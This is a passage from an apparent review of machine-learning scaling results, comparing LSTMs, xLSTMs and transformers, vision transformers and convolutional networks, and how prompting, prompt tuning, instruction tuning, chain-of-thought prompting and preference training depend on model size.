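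The transformer led throughout the range of these fits, and its lead grew with scale. The two fitted lines would meet at around 10^13 FLOP, below the smallest runs. The smallest tests would have suggested a gain of about 6, while the extrapolation predicts dozens.

The slope is more trustworthy if the LSTM was well configured. Gundlach and colleagues took most settings from Melis and colleagues but tested dropout themselves, and found that a small LSTM reached a loss of 5.9 without it and 6.5 with it. Web text was plentiful, so there was little memorising for dropout to prevent. They also tried two-layer LSTMs, which did worse than one-layer ones at all sizes.

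A single layer is reasonable in this range but doubtful outside it. Droppo and Elibol found that the best LSTMs have one layer for every 256 units of width. The widest LSTM in the text experiment had 384 units, so the rule gives it one layer or at most two. An LSTM big enough to use 10^19 FLOP should have several, so extending the one-layer trend to that scale predicts the performance of a network that no one would build.

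The vocabulary causes another problem. Each network had a table with one row for each of 50,257 tokens, and used the same table at the output to score every possible next token. In an LSTM with 384 units, the table holds about 19.3 million (384 × 50,257) of the 20.5 million parameters, which leaves only about 1.2 million for the recurrent layer. In the largest transformer, the table takes up less than half of the parameters. Most of the LSTM's compute therefore went into scoring the vocabulary, and making the network wider mostly increased that compute. Melis and colleagues had let their tuner insert a narrower layer before the output, which shrinks the table, and this lowered the perplexity of some of their LSTMs by 2 to 5 points on Penn Treebank. Judging by its parameter count, the LSTM in the scaling experiment had no such layer, and it is unknown whether one would have changed the slope.

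The sequences were only 128 tokens long, which should help the LSTM, because Kaplan and colleagues found that it fell behind on later tokens. But training propagated gradients back only 32 tokens, which makes it hard for the network to learn to retain information over longer spans.

Gundlach and colleagues say that very little has been published on scaling LSTMs, and that better settings could shrink the gap or even change the slope. Finding good settings for transformers took the field years. The statistical error on the exponents is at most 0.001, but it covers only the scatter of the points around the line. The possibility that the LSTMs could have been trained better adds much more uncertainty.

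### Was recurrence at fault, or the old LSTM?

If a fixed-size state is what holds the LSTM back, every recurrent network should scale worse than a transformer. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) tested the xLSTM, a modern recurrent design. It reports 672 training runs with models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters, each run using between 2.8 × 10^18 and 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The smallest of these runs used more compute than the largest in the text experiment above.

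The xLSTM had a lower loss than the transformer at every compute budget in that range. At the ratio of tokens to parameters that is about optimal for transformers, the xLSTM's exponent was 0.047 and the transformer's was 0.050. At higher ratios, the two exponents were within 0.002 of each other.

These numbers are not directly comparable with 0.067 and 0.093, because Beck and colleagues fitted the total loss without subtracting an irreducible part. If the loss above a constant E has exponent a, the total loss L has a local exponent of a · (L − E)/L. At 10^17 FLOP, the fits by Gundlach and colleagues give a loss of about 4.2 for the transformer and 4.8 for the LSTM, which convert to local exponents of about 0.050 and 0.040. On this measure, the old LSTM lags the transformer by about 0.010, and the xLSTM lags it by 0.003 or less. The comparison is rough, because the conversion holds at only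 one point and the two studies used different data.

| Study | Data | Recurrent exponent | Transformer exponent | Fitted to | Ahead in the range tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Droppo and Elibol | speech | 0.167 | 0.197 | loss above 0.306 | LSTM at small sizes |
| Gundlach and colleagues | web text | 0.067 | 0.093 | loss above 1.9 | transformer |
| Beck and colleagues | web text | 0.047 | 0.050 | total loss | xLSTM |

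The xLSTM leads because it skips the comparisons between tokens that a transformer makes. It therefore needs fewer operations per token, and the same amount of computation can train a larger model. Models of the same size are about equally good. When Beck and colleagues plotted the loss of optimally trained models against their number of parameters, both designs fell close to the same line.

That saving depends on the sequence length, which was 8,192 tokens in the main runs. By Kaplan and colleagues' operation count, the comparisons take T/(12d) times as many operations as the rest of the transformer, where T is the sequence length and d is the width of the model. At 8,192 tokens, that ratio is 1.3 for a width of 512 but only a sixth for a width of 4,096. The xLSTM's advantage should therefore be largest for small models and shrink as models get bigger, which may be why its exponent is slightly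 lower. With sequences of 128 tokens, as in the LSTM experiment, the advantage would nearly vanish. Beck and colleagues found that it grew as they lengthened the sequences from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens.

The results call for some caution because several of the researchers work at NXAI, the company behind the xLSTM, and one of them, Sepp Hochreiter, co-invented the original LSTM. They trained both designs with a recipe they had developed for the xLSTM, and they compared only loss, not performance on tasks. Their transformers do look sound, since the best model size grew with compute at almost exactly the rate an independent study had found. Even if the recipe slightly favored the xLSTM, a rough tie across more than four orders of magnitude would still contradict the idea that recurrent networks must scale badly.

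The xLSTM differs from the original LSTM in many ways at once. Its memory is a set of matrices instead of a single list of numbers. As in a transformer, feed-forward layers that process each token separately alternate with its other layers, which here are recurrent. Its memory update is also linear, meaning that the old memory is multiplied by one term and added to another, and neither term depends on the old memory. In the original LSTM, both terms depend on it through the previous output. The scaling study cannot show which of these changes improved the slope.

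Later work on simplified and adapted LSTMs suggests that a nonlinear update of the memory is not a handicap in itself. Feng, Tung and colleagues (2024), in *Were RNNs All We Needed?*, cut the LSTM and its relative the GRU (gated recurrent unit) down to minimal versions that train in parallel, and these rivalled transformers on a range of tasks. Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, kept the dependence on the old memory and trained adapted LSTMs and GRUs of up to 7 billion parameters, with perplexity comparable to that of transformers of similar size. The remaining possible causes of the old network's disadvantage are its small memory, its lack of feed-forward layers and its limited tuning. Separating them would take scaling runs that add one change at a time to the 1997 design, with the same care over learning rates at each step, and nobody has published these.

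It also means that the 77-fold gain is specific to the two recipes compared, as was the crossover between neural and phrase-based translation. The transformer may have a very large advantage at scale over a one-layer LSTM from 2017 but almost none over the best recurrent network anyone could have designed.

### Compute per operation and compute per hour

All the exponents above compare networks at equal numbers of operations. But a laboratory has limited chip time, and an LSTM performs fewer operations per second than a transformer on the same chips. Suppose it performs a tenth as many. If it also needs 7.9 times as many operations to reach the same loss, it needs 79 times as much chip time. FLOP counts leave out the tenfold difference in speed, which has nothing to do with how well the networks learn from data.

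Developers can partly avoid the problem by processing many sequences in parallel, since sequences do not depend on one another, but the benefit shrinks as the batch grows. The data needed to reach a given loss is proportional to 1 + B/B_crit, where B is the batch size and B_crit is the critical batch size, which Kaplan and colleagues measured for their transformers. Up to the critical size, larger batches need little extra compute. At ten times the critical size, a run uses 5.5 times as much compute as at the critical size, and most of it is wasted. Very large clusters therefore also need parallelism within each sequence.

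Linear recurrences allow this through a trick with pairs. If c_t = a_t · c_(t−1) + b_t, then substituting the same rule for c_(t−1) gives

c_t = (a_t · a_(t−1)) · c_(t−2) + (a_t · b_(t−1) + b_t)

which has the same form but jumps two steps. Combining these double steps gives jumps of four, then eight, and so on, so a sequence of 1,024 tokens takes 10 rounds of parallel work instead of 1,024 steps in a row. The xLSTM relies on its linear memory to process whole stretches of a sequence in parallel.

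The trick fails for the original LSTM because its factors depend on memory it has not yet computed. Danieli and colleagues handled this with Newton's method, which solves equations by repeated approximation. They start from a guess for the state at every position, replace the true update near each guess with a linear one, solve the linear chain by combining pairs, and use the answer as the next guess. Three repetitions were enough for all their networks. The procedure takes extra operations, and they had to redesign the cells to keep the matrices simple, because with ordinary matrices the computation for each combination would grow with the cube of the state's size. They report speeds up to 665 times that of a plain step-by-step run.

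The figure of 665 compares two ways of running the same recurrent network, so it does not measure how much faster a transformer was in 2017, but it roughly indicates how much hardware performance the step-by-step method can leave unused. Danieli and colleagues say they are the first to train classical nonlinear recurrent networks at 7 billion parameters, eight years after the transformer appeared.

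By 2025, recurrent networks designed for parallel computation had largely closed the speed gap with transformers. In tests by Beck and colleagues, an xLSTM took 30 to 50 percent less time than a transformer of the same size to process a 16,000-token prompt and produce the first new token. The tests used a single graphics processor and did not measure training speed.

The hardware problem probably affected the statistical comparison too. Large LSTMs were slow to train, so researchers had little reason to build them or to work out how their depth, learning rate and output layer should change with size. This is partly why there are so few of the tuning results whose scarcity Gundlach and colleagues complain about, and some of the gap they measured at equal compute may therefore also be due to the hardware.

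## Vision transformers against convolutional networks, 2020 to 2026

Convolutional networks had dominated image recognition benchmarks for almost a decade by 2020. That year, researchers at Google reported that a transformer did worse than convolutional networks after training on about a million images and better after training on 300 million. Their result became the standard example of one method overtaking another as training data grows. Later work closed most of the transformer's deficit on small datasets and cast doubt on its lead on the largest ones.

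### What each design assumes about images

A convolutional layer detects small patterns in an image by sliding a filter, often 3 × 3 pixels, across it and computing a weighted sum of the pixels under the filter at each position. With three colour values per pixel, such a filter has 27 weights, which the layer reuses at every position. A unit connected to every pixel of a 224 × 224 image would need 150,528 weights.

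Convolutional networks are built on the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A network that has learned to recognise an eye in the top left corner can therefore recognise one in the bottom right. Later layers apply filters to the outputs of earlier ones, so each layer covers a larger area, and the last layers can combine information from the whole image.

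The vision transformer (ViT), which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), leaves out most of the assumptions about images that are built into convolutional networks. It cuts a 224 × 224 image into 196 square patches and treats each patch as a token. Every patch can exchange information with every other from the first layer. The network also receives a learned list of numbers for each position, but at the start of training these numbers carry no information about the layout of the image, such as the fact that patch 15 lies directly below patch 1. The feed-forward layers process every patch in the same way, but the network has to learn all the spatial relations between patches from examples.

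Given enough images, a vision transformer learns spatial structure that a convolutional network has built in. After training, the numbers representing position were similar for nearby patches, and their pattern showed the image's rows and columns. Some attention heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation) in the lowest layers used only small neighbourhoods, much as a convolution does. This local attention was less pronounced when Dosovitskiy and colleagues put a small convolutional network in front of the transformer, which suggests that those heads served a similar function to convolutions.

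### The ranking at 1.3 million, 14 million and 300 million images

Vision researchers usually pretrain a network on a large general collection of labelled images, then fine-tune it by training it briefly on the dataset they care about. Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained models on ImageNet (1.3 million images in 1,000 categories), on its parent ImageNet-21k (14 million) and on JFT-300M, a private Google collection of 303 million. They then fine-tuned each model on ImageNet and measured its accuracy, the share of test images it classified correctly.

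The convolutional networks in the comparison were ResNets, a standard type in which layers add their output to their input. In *Big Transfer (BiT)*, Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019) had pretrained ResNets of several sizes on the same three collections. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in percent. In the transformers' names, the letter stands for the size (Base, Large or Huge) and the number for the patch width in pixels.

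| Pretraining images | ViT-B/16 (86M parameters) | ViT-L/16 (307M) | ViT-H/14 (632M) | Largest ResNet (928M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 77.9 | 76.5 | not reported | 81.3 |
| 14 million | 84.0 | 85.2 | 85.1 | 85.4 |
| 303 million | 84.2 | 87.1 | 88.0 | 87.5 |

With 1.3 million images, the ResNet led by 3.4 points. With 14 million the two designs were about level, and with 303 million the largest transformer was ahead by half a point. The ResNet had an advantage in this table because Kolesnikov and colleagues fine-tuned it on larger images (480 pixels wide instead of 384). With even larger images and weight averaging, ViT-H/14 reached 88.55 percent.

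The three collections differ in their categories and labels as well as their size, so Dosovitskiy and colleagues also trained on random subsets of JFT-300M with 9, 30 and 90 million images, and on the full set. They compared networks that take about the same time to run. ViT-B/32 did much worse than a ResNet-50 when trained on 9 million images but better when trained on 90 million or more, and ViT-L/16 showed the same pattern against a larger ResNet. The ResNets' performance also levelled off sooner as the training set grew.

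"An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words" (2020) used the same hyperparameters for every training-set size and added no regularization (measures against memorising the training set) for the small subsets, in order to compare the designs themselves. But regularization matters most when data is scarce, so the experiment overstates how much data a well-trained transformer needs.

The crossover depended on the amount of training data, not on training compute. In another experiment, Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained every network on the full 303 million images and varied the compute. ViT-B/32 reached 80.7 percent accuracy with 55 × 10^18 FLOP, and a ResNet-101 needed 96 × 10^18 to match it. ViT-L/16 reached 87.1 percent with 1,567 × 10^18, and a large ResNet reached 87.2 percent with 3,306 × 10^18. The ResNets thus needed about 1.7 times the transformer's compute at the lower accuracy and 2.1 times at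 the higher, although the transformer's compute had grown almost thirtyfold. The paper's estimate of this ratio, averaged over five test datasets, was 2 to 4. With plentiful data, the transformer's advantage seems to change little with compute, although two pairs of models on one test are thin evidence.

Comparing published models gives a much larger figure. ViT-L/16 slightly outperformed the largest ResNet with about a fifteenth of the chip time. Dosovitskiy and colleagues warn that training schedules and other settings also affect such comparisons, and the ResNet made 40 passes through the data, compared with 14 for the transformer.

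### More data helped only if the network grew too

Big Transfer had already found a dependence on scale within a single design, the ResNet. Kolesnikov and colleagues trained five sizes of ResNet on each of the three collections. Larger networks brought little benefit on ImageNet alone but a lot on the two larger collections. The smallest network, a ResNet-50, could do worse after training on 300 million images than on 14 million, so a researcher who tested only that network might have concluded that data beyond 14 million images was useless.

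The amount of training had to grow as well. A standard ImageNet run processes about 100 million images, counting repeats. When Kolesnikov and colleagues processed the same number from ImageNet-21k, the result was worse than training on ImageNet, which has a tenth of the images. With three to ten times more training, ImageNet-21k gave clearly better results. On JFT-300M, the error of one network seemed flat even after eight GPU-weeks of training, but it clearly fell over eight GPU-months.

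The vision transformers behaved the same way. ViT-B/32 scored 81.3 percent after pretraining on 14 million images and 80.7 percent after 303 million, while ViT-L/32 gained more than three points from the same increase in data.

### Does inductive bias explain the crossover?

Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias". On this account, the assumptions built into convolutional networks help when there are few training images but become a limit when there are many. This explanation is still standard. *A Comparative Study of Vision Transformers and CNNs for Few-Shot Rigid Transformation* (2025), for example, repeats it as background.

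The subset experiment fits this account, and so does the local attention that the transformer learned. The strongest support may come from the hybrids, which process the image with a small ResNet before the transformer. A hybrid reached 84.9 percent accuracy with 106 × 10^18 FLOP, while the pure ViT-B/16 reached 84.2 percent with twice as much compute. At about 1,600 × 10^18 FLOP, hybrid and pure transformer both reached 87.1 percent. Built-in convolution helped in small runs but not in large ones, although Dosovitskiy and colleagues had expected it to help at any size. All these models were trained on 303 million images, so convolution was saving compute here, not data.

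The number of parameters also seems to explain part of the crossover. In the subset experiment, ResNet-50 and ViT-Base took about the same time to run, but ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters and ViT-Base has 86 million, because convolutions reuse each weight many times and so do more operations per parameter. A network with more parameters memorises a small dataset more easily and can store more from a large one, whatever assumptions about images are built into it. The table above shows a similar crossover between two transformers, with the larger ViT-L/16 behind ViT-B/16 at 1.3 million images and three points ahead at 303 million.

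Parameter count can't fully explain the crossover, though. The ResNet paired with ViT-L/16 has roughly 240 million parameters, not far below the transformer's 307 million, and the transformer still overtook it as the dataset grew. Inductive bias probably explains some of the difference on small datasets. The claim that this bias limits accuracy on large datasets depends on the ResNets having levelled off, and a better convolutional network might not have.

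### Better training on small datasets

Within two months of the ViT paper, Touvron, Cord and colleagues trained the same ViT-B architecture on ImageNet alone and raised its accuracy from 77.9 to 83.1 percent (*Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, 2020). Their model, DeiT, used the same network and fine-tuning image size, and the gain came from the training recipe.

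Most of the new recipe was augmentation, which alters the training images so that the network never trains on exactly the same image twice. Mixup blends two images and their labels, CutMix pastes a piece of one image into another, and random erasing blanks out a rectangle. Without Mixup and CutMix, accuracy before fine-tuning fell from 81.8 to 75.8 percent. Accuracy dropped below 5 percent when Touvron and colleagues left out either random erasing or stochastic depth (which skips layers at random during training), possibly because the other settings were no longer suitable. A laboratory that tried a vision transformer on ImageNet without one of these techniques could easily have given up on the design.

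Convolutional networks still had a small lead. RegNetY-16GF, which has 84 million parameters and was trained with a similar procedure, scored 82.9 percent, compared with 81.8 percent for DeiT at the same image size. On CIFAR-10, a set of only 50,000 tiny images, RegNetY-16GF scored 98.0 percent and DeiT 97.5 percent without pretraining.

Touvron and colleagues narrowed the gap further with distillation, in which a network learns to reproduce the outputs of a trained teacher network. A student taught by a transformer with 81.8 percent accuracy reached 81.9 percent, while one taught by a convolutional network with 80.0 percent accuracy reached 82.7 percent. They think the student probably inherits the teacher's inductive bias, which would explain why the less accurate teacher produced the better student. Their best distilled model reached 85.2 percent, compared with 84.2 percent for the same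 architecture pretrained on 303 million images.

Augmentation may work partly in the same way. From shifted and distorted images, the transformer learns that such changes do not alter what a picture contains, which is partly built into a convolutional network. This explanation does not apply to augmentation that blends two photographs, so it is at best part of the reason.

Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *How to train your ViT?*, measured how far augmentation and regularization could make up for less training data. They tried 28 combinations on transformers of several sizes. With the right combination, a transformer trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images was about as accurate as the same model trained on ten times as many images without augmentation or regularization. With longer training as well, transformers trained on ImageNet-21k matched or beat those that Dosovitskiy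 and colleagues had trained on JFT-300M.

This substitution saves data but not compute, since models of similar accuracy needed about the same compute either way. It also worked less well on other tasks. When Steiner and colleagues transferred models to 19 different tasks, those trained on the 13 million images of ImageNet-21k did significantly better than those trained on ImageNet with equal compute, even though the difference on ImageNet itself was much less clear.

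As in machine translation, tuning moved the crossover a long way. It is hard to say how far, because Steiner and colleagues compared no purely convolutional networks, and these were improving too. In *Revisiting ResNets*, Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021) raised the ImageNet accuracy of a ResNet-200 from 79.0 to 82.2 percent with better training alone, and to 83.4 with two small changes to the architecture. By 2021, the best of a newer convolutional family, the NFNets, had reached 86.8 percent without extra data, and convolutional networks kept a lead when trained on ImageNet alone.

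### Convolutional networks on four billion images

The ResNets of 2020 were a weak baseline for large datasets as well. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) introduced ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with modernised design choices that competed well with transformers on several vision benchmarks. In the most direct test at very large scale, *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues trained NFNets on JFT-4B, a collection of about 4 billion labelled images. They kept the 2021 architecture unchanged and tuned only simple settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data.

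They compared their best NFNet with published results for vision transformers, measuring training in core-hours on version 4 of Google's TPU chips.

| Model | Pretraining data | TPU-v4 core-hours | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ (convolutional) | JFT-4B | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | JFT-3B | 120,000 (estimate) | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | JFT-3B | 130,000 (estimate) | 90.3% |
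| ViT-G/14 | JFT-3B | 280,000 (estimate) | 90.45% |

With one more change to the fine-tuning, the NFNet reached 90.4 percent. As in language models, its loss on held-out images fell along a straight line on logarithmic axes as compute grew. Smith and colleagues conclude that there is no strong evidence that pretrained vision transformers outperform pretrained convolutional networks in a fair comparison.

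The comparison in "ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale" is imperfect because other researchers trained the transformers, using slightly different pretraining data, and because the NFNets were optimised for TPU-v4 chips. On the older TPU-v3 chips, the paper estimates that the NFNet would take about 250,000 core-hours (it prints 250, evidently meaning thousands), while ViT-g/14 took 210,000 and SoViT-400m/14 took 230,000. A difference of this size could change the result of a close comparison.

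ImageNet accuracy also distinguishes poorly between models that score around 90 percent. When Kolesnikov and colleagues had people review the mistakes of their best ResNet, the reviewers clearly preferred the official label to the model's answer in only 19 percent of cases. Many of the remaining errors involve disputable labels, so two networks can tie on ImageNet even when one has learned considerably more. Comparing loss on the same held-out images would be more sensitive, but Smith and colleagues report that loss only for the NFNets.

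Even so, their result undermines the claim that convolution limits performance when data is plentiful. Their largest run made eight passes through the collection, processing about 32 billion images. Vision transformers had needed a half to a quarter of the compute of the 2020 ResNets to reach the same performance, but they roughly tied with a better convolutional network.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

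Recent evidence is mixed, and few comparisons isolate the architecture. The clearest sign of a difference in scaling comes from medicine. *nnFoundation* (2026) reports pretraining two sizes of each design on 630,000 three-dimensional radiology scans. Enlarging the transformer from 205 to 674 million parameters improved results substantially. Enlarging the convolutional network from 102 to 696 million brought no consistent benefit, and the developers kept the small one. The convolutional network was better at local tasks and the transformer at global ones. Transformers seem to gain more from added parameters, but two sizes of each design are too few to estimate a scaling trend, and 630,000 scans may be too few for a large convolutional network to benefit from its size.

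Most other comparisons use published models, which differ in many ways. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) compares image networks as components of systems that answer questions about pictures. With more pretraining data or higher-resolution images, vision transformers generally improved at answering questions but did not consistently improve at locating objects. MambaVision, a network based partly on a recurrent design, did not reliably improve at either. The paper cautions that the data, image size, number of tokens and model size all changed together.

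The leading vision models have moved to other kinds of pretraining. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports that the transformer DINOv2 processed 1.9 billion images in pretraining, DINOv3 4.1 billion and AIMv2 12.3 billion, counting repeats. The largest NFNet run processed more images than any of these, so too small a scale does not explain the tie that Smith and colleagues found. But their networks learned from category labels, which these models mostly do not use. The radiology networks also learned without labels, by filling in hidden parts of a scan. Convolutional networks might keep up with transformers in one kind of pretraining but not the other.

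Transformers also have practical advantages unrelated to accuracy. Smith and colleagues mention that developers can use similar components for images and text. The dominance of transformers in large vision systems is therefore only weak evidence that they learn better from images than convolutional networks do.

### Whether designs chosen on small image datasets carry over

Short experiments can also favour the wrong way to enlarge an image network. Bello and colleagues enlarged ResNets either by adding layers or by widening the existing ones. Widening was better in runs of 10 passes through ImageNet, adding layers was better by a large margin at 350 passes, and the result at 100 depended on the image size. They suspect that widening does worse in long runs because it adds more parameters, which let the network memorise more. Earlier rules for enlarging networks came from small models or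 short runs. Bello and colleagues instead recommend testing a few models of different sizes at the full training length.

Training settings can mislead in the same way. Kolesnikov and colleagues found that a lower weight decay, which pulls the weights less strongly towards zero, made a network improve faster at first but perform worse by the end. Steiner and colleagues found that almost any augmentation or regularization helped on ImageNet. With ten times as many images and the same compute, augmentation or regularization hurt all but the largest models. When compute also increased tenfold, it helped more models again.

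Testing changes one at a time can also miss those that help only in combination. When Bello and colleagues trained a ResNet-200 for 350 passes over the training data instead of 90, its accuracy fell by half a percentage point. The longer training improved accuracy only after they added regularization.

Panda, Merler and colleagues (2020), in *NASTransfer*, studied four programs that search automatically for good network designs. Searching directly on a huge dataset takes too much computation. They estimated that one of the programs would have needed about 19 years on a single graphics processor for ImageNet-22K, another name for the 14-million-image collection. They therefore ran the searches on small datasets and trained the winning designs on large ones. Surprisingly, designs found on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 did as well on ImageNet-22K as designs found on samples of ImageNet-22K itself,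 or better.

The ranking of the search programs was much less stable. Using designs found on CIFAR-10, DARTS ranked first of the four on ImageNet with 71.6 percent, and ENAS ranked last with 56.6 percent. When Panda and colleagues repeated the final training with a different random seed, ENAS scored 72.7 percent and came first. Stacking 60 copies of the building block instead of 20 also reversed the order, with ENAS at 72.6 percent and DARTS last at 54.0 percent. They did not study how much of that second reversal was due to chance, and memory limits forced them to use smaller batches for the deeper networks.

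All four programs chose from the same set of convolutional building blocks, so their success with CIFAR-10 shows only that a small dataset can be used to find a reasonable design within one family. Designs drawn at random from that set averaged 70.5 percent on ImageNet, close to the best searched designs, so a small dataset was unlikely to lead to a bad choice. Choosing between a transformer and a convolutional network in 2020 was a harder test, and the architecture that did better on a small dataset did worse on a large one.

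## Prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that needed a large model, 2020 to 2026

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict how a text continues. To get useful work out of the model, developers put examples or instructions into its input, or train it further on tasks, human preferences or problems with checkable answers. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers reported that several of these methods clearly helped large models but did little for small ones or made them worse. They measured size in parameters, although the larger models usually also had more training compute, and they mostly reported test scores instead of loss. Both choices make it harder to tell whether these methods require a minimum model size.

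### Learning from examples in the prompt

A user can show a language model a new task by writing a few solved examples followed by an unsolved one, such as three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word. The model continues the pattern without any change to its parameters. This is called few-shot prompting or in-context learning. In zero-shot prompting, the user gives only an instruction.

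*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested prompts with and without examples on eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, the largest being OpenAI's GPT-3. Average accuracy over 42 benchmarks rose steadily with model size when the prompt had no examples, and faster when it included them. Most tasks improved fairly smoothly, so the gap widened with no particular size at which examples began to work.

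In-context learning had given poor results at small scale. GPT-2, OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model of 2019, answered only 4 percent of the questions in the Natural Questions test from a prompt alone, and it was more than 35 points behind the best systems on another test. Brown and colleagues nevertheless trained a model more than 100 times larger, partly because Kaplan and colleagues had found that loss falls smoothly with size. They thought it plausible that in-context learning would improve in the same way.

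Even at 175 billion parameters, prompting did not replace fine-tuning. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks, GPT-3 scored 71.8 when given examples in its prompt, while a fine-tuned model with a sixteenth of its parameters scored 89.3.

### Prompt tuning

*The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) describes prompt tuning, a method between prompting and fine-tuning. A language model turns each input token into a list of numbers. Prompt tuning puts extra lists, which don't correspond to real words, in front of the input. Training adjusts only these lists and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. For the largest model in the paper, which has 11 billion parameters, a prompt of 100 lists contains about 410,000 numbers. A developer can therefore keep one copy of the model and store a small prompt for each task.

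Lester and colleagues compared prompt tuning with full fine-tuning on five sizes of T5, a Google language model. Prompt tuning did worse on the smaller models, but the gap shrank as the models grew, and the two methods were level at 11 billion parameters. The fine-tuning baseline was reasonably strong, since they tuned its batch size and also tried a version trained on all eight tasks together.

The largest model was also the least sensitive to settings. It did well with a prompt of a single vector, whereas most of the smaller models needed around 20. The method of initialization mattered a lot for small models and hardly at all for the largest. Poorly chosen settings would therefore have made prompt tuning look worse than it was mostly on small models, where a laboratory would probably try it first.

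The results of prompt tuning also depended on how T5 had been pretrained. T5 had learned to fill gaps in sentences, with special symbols marking each gap, so it had never had to continue ordinary text. Before tuning the prompts, Lester and colleagues trained all sizes on ordinary text for an extra 10 percent of the original number of training steps. Without this extra training, only the smallest and largest models worked well. The three in between did worse than the smallest, and on many tasks they never produced a permitted answer and scored zero. With the extra training, results improved steadily with size.

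### Instruction tuning

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues tried to train a model to do new tasks from an instruction alone. They rewrote 62 datasets as instructions, such as a request to translate a sentence into French, with ten phrasings for each dataset. They fine-tuned a Google model with 137 billion parameters on the mixture. To check that it could follow instructions in general, they sorted the datasets into twelve types of task and always tested it on types left out of its training. With no examples in the prompt, the tuned model beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets.

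In one experiment, instruction tuning substantially improved scores on unseen types of task at 68 and 137 billion parameters, and lowered them at 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion. The crossover lies somewhere between 8 and 68 billion, but the experiment included no model sizes in that range.

The researchers suggest that learning the roughly 40 training tasks may use up a small model's capacity, whereas a large model has room left to learn to follow instructions. Another possibility is that the training settings, described as a single learning rate and 30,000 steps, suited the large models but caused the small ones to overfit the training tasks. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

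Instruction tuning did not help on every task, even at full size. The tuned 137-billion-parameter model beat the untuned one on only three of seven datasets where the task was to finish a sentence, which pretraining already teaches.

### Chain-of-thought prompting

In ordinary few-shot prompting, each example consists of a question and its answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added the intermediate steps. An example about tennis balls works out that two cans of three balls make 6, and that 5 + 6 = 11, before giving the answer 11. The model then writes out its own steps before answering.

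The table shows the percentage of problems solved in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with eight examples in the prompt. The researchers presumed the sizes of the GPT-3 models because OpenAI had not confirmed them.

| Model | Parameters | Answer only | With steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 420 million | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 |
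| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

Prompting models to write out their steps reduced accuracy at 8 billion parameters and below, made no real difference at 20 billion, and improved accuracy from 62 billion upwards. Wei and colleagues put the threshold at around 100 billion, but the technique had already tripled PaLM's accuracy at 62 billion. Small models lost little accuracy in absolute terms because they solved almost nothing either way.

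Small models wrote fluent steps that made no sense, and they often gave no final answer. On AQuA, a multiple-choice test with five options, the smallest LaMDA scored 23.5 percent when it answered directly, close to the 20 percent expected from guessing. When it wrote out steps first, it scored 8.3 percent, presumably because it often named no option.

An example with invented numbers shows how steady improvement can produce a crossover. Suppose a problem takes four steps, a model gets each step right with probability s, and one mistake ruins the answer. Writing out the steps then succeeds with probability s⁴. Suppose the model gets 10 percent of problems right by answering directly. Writing out the steps lowers its accuracy to about 6 percent if s = 0.5 and raises it to 66 percent if s = 0.9. The two methods are equally accurate at s = 0.56, and the crossover doesn't require any abrupt change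 inside the model at that point.

The models' actual errors fit this picture fairly well. Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong solutions by the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA and judged 46 percent of them almost correct, apart from one minor mistake such as an arithmetic slip. They also ran a calculator over the sums in the models' written steps. This raised the score of the 20-billion-parameter UL2 on another set of word problems from 19.1 to 42.7 percent, compared with 16.6 percent for answering directly. UL2 was evidently setting up many calculations correctly and then getting the arithmetic wrong, so on those problems the method already worked at 20 billion parameters if something else did the sums. On the harder GSM8K, the calculator raised UL2's score only from 4.4 to 6.9 percent.

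The model size at which reasoning steps began to help also varied with the task. On a test of commonsense questions, prompting with reasoning steps raised UL2's score from 34 to 51 percent but lowered the largest GPT-3 model's score from 79.5 to 73.5 percent.

### The cost of training on human preferences

Companies that build chat assistants train them on human judgments. In the procedure used in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), people talk to a model and choose the better of two replies. A second model, the preference model, learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model to write replies that the preference model scores highly. The aim is a helpful and harmless assistant, and the worry at the time was that the training would make the model less capable.

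Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, found that preference training lowered smaller models' average accuracy on seven tests of knowledge and language. At 13 and 52 billion parameters, it raised accuracy when the prompt had no examples and left it about the same when the prompt had some. Preference training on ordinary conversations, with almost no code, also made small code models worse at Python problems and larger ones better. They left the 3-billion-parameter code model out of this comparison because its reinforcement learning was unstable.

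The gains from preference training were modest. A few code examples in the prompt helped the 52-billion-parameter model slightly more than preference training did, and preference training gave no gain when the prompt already had examples. These results suggest that the larger models mainly learned to treat a question as a request, which examples also convey, and probably did not gain new knowledge.

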